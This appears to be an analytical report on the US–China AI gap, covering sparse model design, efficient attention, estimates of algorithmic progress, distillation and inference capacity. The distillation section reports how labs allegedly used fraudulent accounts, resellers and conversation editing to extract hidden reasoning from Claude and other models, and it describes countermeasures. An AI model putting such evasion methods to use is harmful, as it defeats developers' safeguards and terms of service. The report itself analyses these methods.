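In a sparse model, the experts sit on different chips, so if the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, some chips are overloaded while others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explains, DeepSeek instead adds a small correction to each expert's routing score. After every training step, it lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 896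 experts and runs 16 per token. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot calculates the corrections directly from the distribution of scores, so they adapt faster than they would with DeepSeek's fixed steps.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active | Operations per token generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 74 billion |
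| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 98 billion |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 208 billion |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | 748 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | 1.1% or 2.1% | 32 billion |

The last column assumes two FLOP per active parameter and leaves out the extra work of attending to long texts. K3 needs nearly three times as many operations per token as V3, so Moonshot has used sparsity to build a bigger model rather than to reduce computation. DeepSeek did aim to reduce computation with V4.1-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a design in which most of the user's prompt passes through only the first half of the layers.

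### Reading long texts

For each token, attention computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. The model compares the token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, then averages those tokens' values, giving more weight to values whose keys match the query best. It stores the keys and values in the KV cache to avoid computing them again. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of that length.

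A common design stores eight keys and eight values per token in each layer. Each key or value contains 128 two-byte numbers, so a token needs 4,096 bytes per layer. With 60 layers and a million tokens, the cache would take about 250 gigabytes, nearly filling the memory of an Nvidia B300 for a single user. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on V4, says its models' cache is about 2% the size of that design's, which would be about 5 gigabytes in this example.

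DeepSeek's older solution, multi-head latent attention, compresses each token's keys and values into one short list of numbers and stores only that list and a little information about the token's position. The company developed it for V2 and kept it in V3.

Sparse attention also cuts the number of comparisons between queries and keys. A small, fast network called an indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the model attends only to those with the highest scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, uses DeepSeek's version in 24 of its 93 layers and selects up to 2,048 positions for each token, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Full attention over a million tokens takes about 500 billion comparisons. Selecting 2,048 positions per token reduces that to about 2 billion, plus the indexer's work.

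V4 shortens the list before searching it. Some layers merge the entries of every few tokens into one and select among the merged entries. Others merge many more tokens at a time and attend to all the merged entries. Both keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since those usually matter most. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much cache, even though it has more active parameters. The savings are much smaller on short texts, where attention isn't most of the computation.

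Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) is a form of linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size table. For each new token, the model looks up the table's current value for the token's key, compares it with the new value and writes in the difference. Older contents gradually fade, each row at its own rate.

A fixed table loses detail, so K3 uses KDA in three of every four layers and full attention in the fourth. Only a quarter of the layers then need a growing cache. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that an earlier experimental model used up to 75% less memory this way and, at a million tokens, produced output up to six times faster.

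KDA has also done well outside Moonshot. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another developer's model, found that replacing an older form of linear attention with KDA raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points in tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters.

These savings help with training as well as with serving users, because reinforcement learning requires the model to write out millions of long answers.

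### Getting through training on fewer chips

An H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so rounding errors can spoil a training run. DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for most of V3's multiplications and more precise formats for the sensitive parts. V4 and K3 store some of their weights in four bits. On today's chips, V4's 4-bit weights save memory but don't speed up the multiplications, though DeepSeek thinks future hardware could make those multiplications a third more efficient.

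DeepSeek also worked around slow links between chips. Each token must reach the chips that hold its experts, so DeepSeek divides the work into waves, and the chips compute one wave while sending the next. *DeepSeek-V4* calculates how fast the links must be. Sending a token to one expert takes 6*hd* operations and 3*h* bytes of traffic, where *h* is the length of the token's representation and *d* is the width of the expert. The ratio is 2*d*, or 6,144 operations per byte for V4-Pro. An H100 running at its rated 8-bit speed would therefore need about 320 gigabytes a second, and faster links would bring little further benefit.

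DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia and Huawei chips, and it ran models 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong existing software did. The method should help Chinese companies more than American ones, because export-grade and Chinese chips have slower links and so leave more waiting time for it to hide.

DeepSeek saves compute in reinforcement learning with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method it used for R1. Developers had usually trained a second model, often as large as the main model being trained, to predict how well each attempt should score. GRPO uses the average score of a group of attempts instead, so developers don't have to train or store the second model.

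### What K3's factor of 2.5 means

Moonshot says that KDA, Attention Residuals, greater sparsity, and better training methods and data together improved K3's "overall scaling efficiency" about 2.5 times over K2's.

Attention Residuals change how layers pass on their results. In a standard Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so after 93 layers the early contributions are heavily diluted. In K3, each layer instead computes how much to take from earlier blocks of layers. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this change needed 20% less training compute to match a standard one, a factor of 1.25. Raschka reports a training overhead of about 4%. If the gains multiply, the other changes account for a factor of two.

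K3 came out a year after K2 (Tom's Hardware, *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena*, 2026), so Moonshot's 2.5-fold improvement is below most estimates of the whole field's annual progress. The comparison is a little unfair to Moonshot because its figure probably leaves out improvements in reinforcement learning, but the figure is not evidence that Moonshot improved faster than everyone else.

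DeepSeek has used more compute as well as better methods. V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, so by the six-FLOP rule its pretraining took:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is three times the size of V3's run sixteen months earlier. At fivefold growth a year, frontier runs would have grown more than eightfold in that time.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls. The simplest way is to pick a level of capability, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through the results. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does this for many levels and takes a subjectively weighted average of the slopes. Such lines often rest on a handful of models. Ho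 and colleagues warn that careless use of their data could suggest that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, each year.

Other researchers fit one equation to many models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) relates loss to compute and date. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to separate the effects of compute, release period and developer. They find that progress shared across developers between early 2023 and late 2024 had the same effect as increasing compute 7.5 times, or about 3.5 times a year.

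Researchers can also estimate algorithmic progress from prices or from METR's time horizons. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark result falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It then looks only at open models, where competition affects prices less, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) calculates how much compute growth would explain the rise in time horizons and subtracts the actual growth. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews earlier estimates and adds a guess for post-training, which most of those estimates largely miss.

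| Estimate | Based on | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of open models | 3 times |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores | About 3.5 times |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | METR's time horizons | 3.5 times (2 to 37) |
| Ho and colleagues | Many benchmarks combined | 6 times (1 to 50) |
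| Epoch AI | Judgement, including post-training | 10 times (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level | 60 times |

The table supports a rough estimate of "several times a year," but not a much more precise one. Many of these methods also assume that all developers are equally efficient at any given date, which is in doubt for the United States and China.

MIRI's figure is the relevant one for a follower, even though it looks like an outlier, because it measures the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match an existing capability level. With training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency improving 60-fold, a tenfold compute gap becomes a lag of just under five months. That would explain most of the observed lag without assuming that Chinese developers are unusually efficient. However, the model that reaches an old level with the least compute is often a small one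 trained on a larger model's outputs, so the 60-fold figure probably includes gains from distillation.

Architecture may also explain less of the efficiency gain than the Chinese papers suggest. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, V3 would be a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Epoch AI doubts that changes in architecture and training algorithms could produce a gain that large, and thinks better data contributed a large share. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, so progress from better data may favour the richer US labs.

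### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues give another reason to think that rich companies benefit more. They removed improvements from small Transformers one at a time and measured how much more compute each model then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one that took more compute. Extrapolating to the compute used by notable models in 2023, they estimated that the switch multiplied efficiency by 352. Adopting Hoffmann's balance between model size and training text multiplied it by another 3.7, and all other changes together by 2.6. The first two changes, whose benefits grow with scale, account for 88% of the total gain,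 measured in logarithms.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that one old invention saves more and more compute as training runs grow, which can look like a steady flow of new inventions in the statistics.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a deliberately extreme formula for the effect, with *A* for the quality of the methods and *T* for training compute:

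capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute and the follower has 1. Both know the same methods, which multiply effective compute by 10 at the leader's scale but give no gain at the follower's. The leader then has 100 units of effective compute and the follower has 1, so a tenfold advantage has become a hundredfold one.

The actual effect is much weaker. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew by a factor of about 2.6 for each tenfold increase in compute. American and Chinese companies both use Transformers now, so that switch no longer separates them. Newer inventions could still do so if they behave the same way, but the study covers none from after 2023. Its largest model had 29 million parameters, so its figures for large models depend on a very long extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found this kind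 of effect negligible, and Gundlach and colleagues found almost none in the post-2017 Transformer changes they tested.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that causation might run the other way. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If so, a company that expects to stay short of compute could look for methods that suit smaller runs.

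### Did scarcity make Chinese companies efficient?

Many observers think the shortage of chips pushed Chinese labs to become more efficient. Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, says in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that Chinese companies found forms of attention that need less compute because they lacked the compute to run inefficient ones. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs ...* cites Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind, who says that Moonshot built its Mooncake software because it didn't have enough chips.

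Scarcity convincingly explains particular techniques, since a company with faster links between chips than the H800's would have had less reason to work so hard at hiding communication delays. It is a weaker explanation of efficiency in general. If scarcity made developers efficient, the smallest ones should get the most from their compute, but Mertens and colleagues find that every major developer gets more than the small ones do. DeepSeek's advantage over small developers is a factor of 2.3, and Microsoft, one of the world's biggest owners of AI chips, has an advantage of 60.5.

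Those factors are weak evidence about today's frontier models because the data end in March 2025 and come from one benchmark. Microsoft's result is also probably due largely to its small Phi models, which it trained on synthetic text. Efficiency varies within companies too, by a factor of 41 between a major developer's strong and weak models. Still, Microsoft's result shows that a company with plenty of chips can be very efficient when it wants a small model.

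American companies also save compute on large models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but beats it on many tests.

Comparisons of individual models limit how large a Chinese advantage in algorithmic efficiency could be. After allowing for their later release, Kimi K2 Thinking and R1 did about as well as an American model with four times their compute. For K3, the factor is only a little over two. These factors also include any gains from distillation, so Chinese methods are at most somewhat better, unless the guesses about American training compute are badly wrong.

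### Who gets to keep the gain

If Moonshot alone had made K3's 2.5-fold improvement and American methods had not improved, a tenfold compute gap would have become a fourfold gap in effective compute, and the predicted lag would have fallen from eight months to five. Once American companies made the same improvement, the ratio would return to ten. Faster shared progress still shortens the lag in months, because the follower can reach the leader's old level sooner with its smaller supply of compute, but it does not change the capability gap in points.

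Besides being under pressure and more willing to try risky designs, Chinese companies may benefit from sharing methods with each other. K3 builds on DeepSeek's latent attention and load balancing, and K3.1 Pro added DeepSeek's sparse attention. This sharing lets companies skip some experiments that others have already run. American companies keep their best methods secret, so they may each be spending money to make the same discoveries.

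But as Epoch AI points out, American companies can also use everything in the Chinese papers. Companies in the two countries already use each other's ideas. Raschka finds that K3's compressed experts are essentially those of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and genaiassembling traces part of that design back to DeepSeek. American companies can also test a Chinese technique at several model sizes before using it, which many Chinese companies don't have enough compute to do.

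Secrecy strengthens this advantage. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that small developers catch up partly because efficient methods spread, and that they would catch up much more slowly if the leaders kept their methods private. A Chinese invention gives its inventor a head start until American companies can use it in their next training run, perhaps a few months later, but the head start can last much longer when an American company keeps its invention secret, at least until somebody else rediscovers it.

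US companies' secrecy also makes Chinese companies, which publish their figures, look unusually efficient. Anyone can look up DeepSeek-V3's active parameters and training tokens and calculate how much compute the training run used, but OpenAI has published neither number for GPT-5.

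## Learning from the leaders: copied methods and distillation

A company that trails the leaders can learn from them in two ways. It can pick up their methods from papers, from people who change jobs, or just from the news that something works. It can also train its own model on answers written by a leader's model, which is called distillation. Copying methods mostly stops the capability gap from growing. Distillation probably shrinks it by a few months, although US officials see Chinese companies as far more dependent on it than several outside researchers do.

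### From o1 to R1

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it described the method only in outline and hid the model's reasoning from users. Its rivals learned mainly that reinforcement learning worked. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI notes that several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute, and reports a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to build one.

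Epoch AI compares one company's success to the first four-minute mile, because the other companies then know that the effort is worth making. Something similar happened in biology with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the rough design built its own version, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

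Methods also spread when researchers change employers. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explains that a valuable secret about training may fit in a single sentence and that researchers often take such secrets with them. Some researchers move between the two countries, as Yao Shunyu did when he left OpenAI for Tencent. Companies also lose information to theft. In 2023 an attacker accessed OpenAI's internal messages and stole details of how it builds its technology. In January 2026 Linwei Ding became the first person convicted of AI-related economic espionage, for taking files from Google, many of them about its AI chips.

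The prediction that a tenfold compute gap gives a lag of eight months assumes that both countries have equally good methods at any given time. Suppose instead that every American method reaches China four months late, as reasoning models did. If methods improve sixfold a year, the delay costs Chinese companies this factor in effective compute:

6^(4/12) ≈ 1.8

The tenfold gap then has the same effect as an 18-fold one, and the lag grows from eight months to ten. So without fast copying, Chinese models would be further behind, but fast copying can't explain why they are closer to the frontier than the formula predicts.

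Epoch AI also doubts that copied methods can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leaders kept improving. American companies gain from the exchange too, because they hire researchers from poorer rivals. Economists have measured similar effects in other industries, and by one estimate a company's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other companies working on related technology increase their research spending by 10%, which is a small benefit compared with a tenfold difference in compute.

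### What distillation is

Google researchers described distillation in 2015 as a way to transfer what a large "teacher" model has learned to a smaller "student". In the strict sense of the word, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible output. For a language model, training minimizes this loss for each token:

loss = −Σ q ln p

Here *q* is the teacher's probability for a possible next token, *p* is the student's probability for the same token, and the sum covers all possible tokens. If the teacher gives "cold" 70% and "icy" 20%, the student learns both numbers.

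Today "distillation" usually means something looser. The student sees only the text that the teacher wrote, in this case probably "cold", and trains on it like any other text, with a loss of −ln *p* for that one token. Averaged over many samples, the two losses are equal, so the main advantage of the strict version is that the student learns more from each token. But Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that outsiders can't use the strict version on the leading American models. Customers reach those models through an API, which lets their software send prompts and receive answers but doesn't reveal the information that the strict version needs.

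A follower can also use a strong model in reinforcement learning, both to write the problems and to judge its own model's attempts. LawAI counts such judging as distillation in the modern sense.

Distillation is common practice. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* reports that Elon Musk, asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly", and that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese open-weight models. The American complaint is that Chinese competitors distill their models against the terms of service, often using fake accounts and tricks to extract reasoning that the developer meant to hide.

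### DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen

DeepSeek published a useful test of distillation along with R1. It took several Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already pretrained and trained them further on 800,000 examples. At around 5,000 tokens each, the examples totaled about 4 billion tokens, or roughly one for every 3,700 in V3's pretraining. DeepSeek then compared the resulting models with R1 on AIME, MATH (a larger and easier set of competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

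| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's MATH score but little more than a third of its AIME score. On GPQA, it scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. The results differ partly because even weak models can score well on MATH, while GPQA also requires a lot of knowledge, which a small model has less room to store.

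The 32-billion-parameter student saves less compute than it first seems to. R1 has 21 times as many parameters in total but uses only slightly more than the student for each token, so the student takes almost as much arithmetic to run. Training the student took little compute only because Alibaba had already done the pretraining. DeepSeek could also train it on R1's full reasoning, while a company copying Claude or GPT has to find a way to extract the reasoning.

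Epoch AI classifies the experiment as distillation in the strict sense, but by its own account the student models learned from written examples, which is distillation in the loose sense. That makes the experiment more relevant to what a company could do through an API.

### How much compute it saves

Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score severalfold on GPQA and by a factor of 100 or more on MATH. Because the two estimates differ so much, neither reliably shows how much distillation improves a model's general ability.

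The evidence on broader ability is patchy. Olmo 3, a fully open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most that sixfold reduction. OpenAI's "mini" models run fast enough to suggest they have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5-mini's only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do worse on tasks that depend on remembering facts.

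One of these cases saves text and the other saves parameters. Neither saving is easy to convert into FLOP, so Epoch AI is unsure of its guess that the saving is several-fold but probably less than tenfold. The table shows how different savings would change the lag of a company with a tenth of the leader's compute, at two growth rates for the leader's effective compute. The 12-fold rate reflects the older, slower estimates of algorithmic progress.

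| Saving from distillation | Remaining compute gap | Lag at 12-fold growth a year | Lag at 30-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 11 months | 8 months |
| 2 times | 5 | 8 months | 6 months |
| 3 times | 3.3 | 6 months | 4 months |
| 5 times | 2 | 3 months | 2 months |

A threefold saving would therefore be enough to explain why most measured lags are shorter than eight months. It would shorten the lag by about four months at the faster rate, whether the original compute gap is fivefold or fiftyfold.

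That probably overstates the effect of distillation. The formula applies the saving to all of a model's training, but an outsider collects far too little text from an API to replace pretraining. American companies also distil, using unreleased internal models to create training data for the ones they sell, so part of the saving cancels out when the two countries are compared. The unexplained factor in compute was about four for R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, which is large enough to include a threefold saving, but it was only a little over two for Kimi K3.

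### The accusations

Anthropic made the most detailed public allegations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. It said the companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary requests.

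MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only 150,000. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly targeted Claude's programming and tool-use skills. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, write uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions, and reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers.

Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls, and it published its conclusions but not its logs. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity. According to Just Security, OpenAI said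 that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and had disguised their requests by sending them through other companies. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models.

Nathan Lambert of Interconnects estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. That is a lot for post-training, since Olmo 3, which Lambert worked on, used a 20-billion-token set of worked examples at that stage. At the same length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.5 to 4 billion tokens. Lambert considered these exchanges negligible, but DeepSeek had needed only about 4 billion tokens to teach the Qwen models. A better reason to discount them is that many of them were grading and political rewriting, which would not have taught a model much reasoning.

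In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a much stronger claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had accused, and said distillation was the "core" of all six companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it left out the cost of data acquired through distillation.

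The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was central. The scale shows that the companies wanted the data, but not how much their models gained from it. Mowshowitz observes that Moonshot would distil even if doing so helped only a little.

Some of the advisory's dates also conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. GPT-5 didn't come out until August 2025, seven months after R1 and even longer after V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek kept updating, but they can't have meant the versions that caused the stock market panic.

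They also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable had been publicly available for only five weeks when K3 was released. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert judged this too short for Fable to have had any effect. Mowshowitz, however, thought K3 had learned a good deal from Claude, probably mostly from Fable. Moonshot could have added Fable's answers in a late round of training, but five weeks is too short for Fable to have shaped most of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

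Two U.S. House committees agreed with the agencies in November. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), a joint report by the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee, found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees had classified briefings and spoke to American developers, so they may know more than they published. But their investigation mainly examined American companies that use Chinese models, and it drew on the September advisory, so it doesn't independently confirm the agencies' view.

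China's foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance, Osmonbekov reports.

### Does Chinese progress depend on it?

Lambert accepts that Chinese companies distil American models but doesn't think this is a crucial reason for their success. He argues that distillation is most useful early in post-training, when a model needs good examples in a field that is new to it. The developer still has to filter the data, write more of it and run extensive reinforcement learning.

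That last stage, reinforcement learning, is hard to copy from another model. It needs attempts by the model being trained, because the aim is to correct that model's tendencies. Generating these attempts takes most of the compute, which developers can't get by opening more Claude accounts. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers put more of their training compute into this stage.

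Lambert also reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Researchers who build open models have struggled to switch to stronger teachers and sometimes get better results from a smaller one. That smaller teacher may well be an open-weight model that anyone can use legally. He has a stake in the argument, because he builds open models with distilled data and fears that Congress will restrict the practice. But others reach similar conclusions. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, calls distillation an efficient way to get a model started on reasoning but "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress. Toner told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the main factor.

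Kimi K3 fits a view between Lambert's and the government's. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that put K3 about eight months behind the frontier, based mainly on the quality of its pretraining. A tenfold compute gap would be expected to produce the same lag without distillation. Mowshowitz judged K3's post-training to be closer to the frontier, at least partly because of distillation, and put the whole model about six months behind. On those estimates, distillation and everything else that helped K3's post-training together shortened the lag by about two months.

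Hacking skills are probably harder to copy from American models, because American companies train them to refuse many hacking requests. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz suggested that this was why K3 was so weak at hacking. Yet the House committees report that, according to an American developer, a newer open-weight model from Z.ai could in September build complete attacks about as well as the restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai may have started from programming skills learned from American models, but it probably had to develop the rest itself.

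A student model can't easily overtake its teacher by imitation alone, because it is trained to reproduce the teacher's output. It can still do better than the teacher on average if the developer discards wrong answers before training or adds enough reinforcement learning afterwards. Lambert thinks Anthropic did something like this when a mid-sized Claude Sonnet model, distilled from the larger Opus, became the company's best. A Chinese company that uses distillation could therefore still take the lead, but it would also need to do its own research.

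### What happens if the leaders cut off access

Because a follower can only distil a model it can access, the surest defence is to keep the best models private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but this means giving up the revenue they would bring in. Google took the milder step of hiding Gemini's reasoning. The three agencies recommend detecting suspicious accounts and subtly altering the answers they receive to make the data less useful for training. Toner warns that many such defences will also harm legitimate customers. Lambert thinks that stopping distillation entirely may be almost impossible and that restricting chips would do far more.

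In October 2026, Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which had been a way to extract the model's reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The US government had not by then put any company on its trade blacklist for distillation.

There are signs that the defences are working. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. The claim comes from one anonymous source, and the model, planned for November, was at most weeks late by then. Still, if the safeguards caused any delay, distillation probably matters to Z.ai's progress. The same source expected the new American limits on rented chips to push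 the release into 2027.

That week Z.ai released GLM-5.4 instead, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, Z.ai will have made up for some of what it lost.

Kevin Xu argues in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that cutting off distillation completely would set Chinese labs back only temporarily. He expects it to hurt independent companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai the most, because giants like ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data. He has also suggested that the United States might do better to let some distillation continue, since companies that rely on it may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead.

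## Inference and deployment: where the compute gap shows

Benchmarks test one copy of a model, so they don't measure how many copies a country can run, how long each can spend on a problem or how fast it answers. These all depend on chips, so a large compute advantage ought to be visible in them even when the best models are nearly equal. The evidence only partly supports this. The two leading American developers earn about ten times as much from AI as six major Chinese companies together, but Chinese companies may well process as many tokens, and American clouds run Chinese models for customers abroad.

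The number of AI copies running can matter as much as their quality. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical AI as productive as a typical American worker. If it were so expensive that only a few copies could run, the world would hardly change, but running a hundred million copies would be similar to doubling the US workforce.

Running extra copies can also make up for a weaker model when success is easy to check. Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker who makes ten has a 65% chance of at least one success, and one who makes 44 has a 99% chance. A military or intelligence agency with more chips could make more attempts on each target or attack more targets at once.

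### What it costs to serve a model

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* works through the costs of running Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each request has two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once and fill the KV cache. In decoding, they generate the answer one token at a time. The time each stage takes depends on whichever is slower, doing the arithmetic or moving data out of memory.

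During prefill, the chips process thousands of tokens together, so arithmetic takes longer than reading memory. During decoding, reading memory takes longer, because the chips must read the model again for every new token. K2.6's parameters take up 500 gigabytes in a 4-bit format and the rack can read 576,000 gigabytes a second, so reading them once takes 0.87 milliseconds. Sparsity doesn't reduce this time much. Each token needs only a few experts, but different users' tokens need different ones, so with many users the chips read nearly the whole model.

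Providers therefore serve many users in one batch. Each user adds a KV cache, which averages 0.28 gigabytes for a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. For *B* users, writing one token each takes:

(500 + 0.28 × *B*) / 576,000 seconds

A single user waits 0.87 milliseconds per token. With 870 users the wait is 1.29 milliseconds, but the rack produces 870 tokens in that time instead of one. Beyond about 870 users, arithmetic speed becomes the limit, and adding users only lengthens the wait. A provider can sell faster answers by using smaller batches, but each token then takes up more of the rack's time. A company with plenty of chips can do this more easily.

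Long contexts require more arithmetic and memory reads per user. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at just 130 users. At 128,000 tokens, one user's cache is about 4 gigabytes, so reading the caches of 120 users takes as long as reading the model's weights.

Two common techniques recover some of the lost time. While the chips wait for memory, they can start processing the next batch's prompts. A small "draft" model can also predict several tokens ahead for the main model to check in one pass, which raises output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 test runs and found that the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory speed. On that basis, the rack generates about 400,000 tokens a second for short prompts. All the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion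 tokens a second, depending on prompt length. Because this 40-fold range applies to the same chips running the same model, companies' token counts are hard to interpret without knowing the length of the prompts.

Demand for inference is shifting towards uses that need more compute. Long agent sessions have grown rapidly since late 2025 and now dominate commercial inference, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026).

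### How many agents two countries could run

Suppose the United States and China run equally good models at the same speed on the same kind of work. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the world's projected chip production from 2025 through 2027 could support. With today's most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent can work 168 hours a week and an employee works about 40, so this means roughly 33 to 170 million agents running at once.

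If the American share came to 100 million agents, China's would depend on whether arithmetic or memory bandwidth was the limit. The United States leads by about 10 to 1 among the top developers in arithmetic capacity, which limits prefill, and by 6.2 to 1 in memory bandwidth, which usually limits decoding.

| | United States | China, 10 to 1 | China, 6.2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once | 100 million | 10 million | 16 million |
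| Equivalent in full-time working hours | 420 million people | 42 million people | 68 million people |

China could also run 100 million agents, but each would have only a tenth or a sixth as many tokens. The agents might reason less, check less of their work or sit idle for most of the day.

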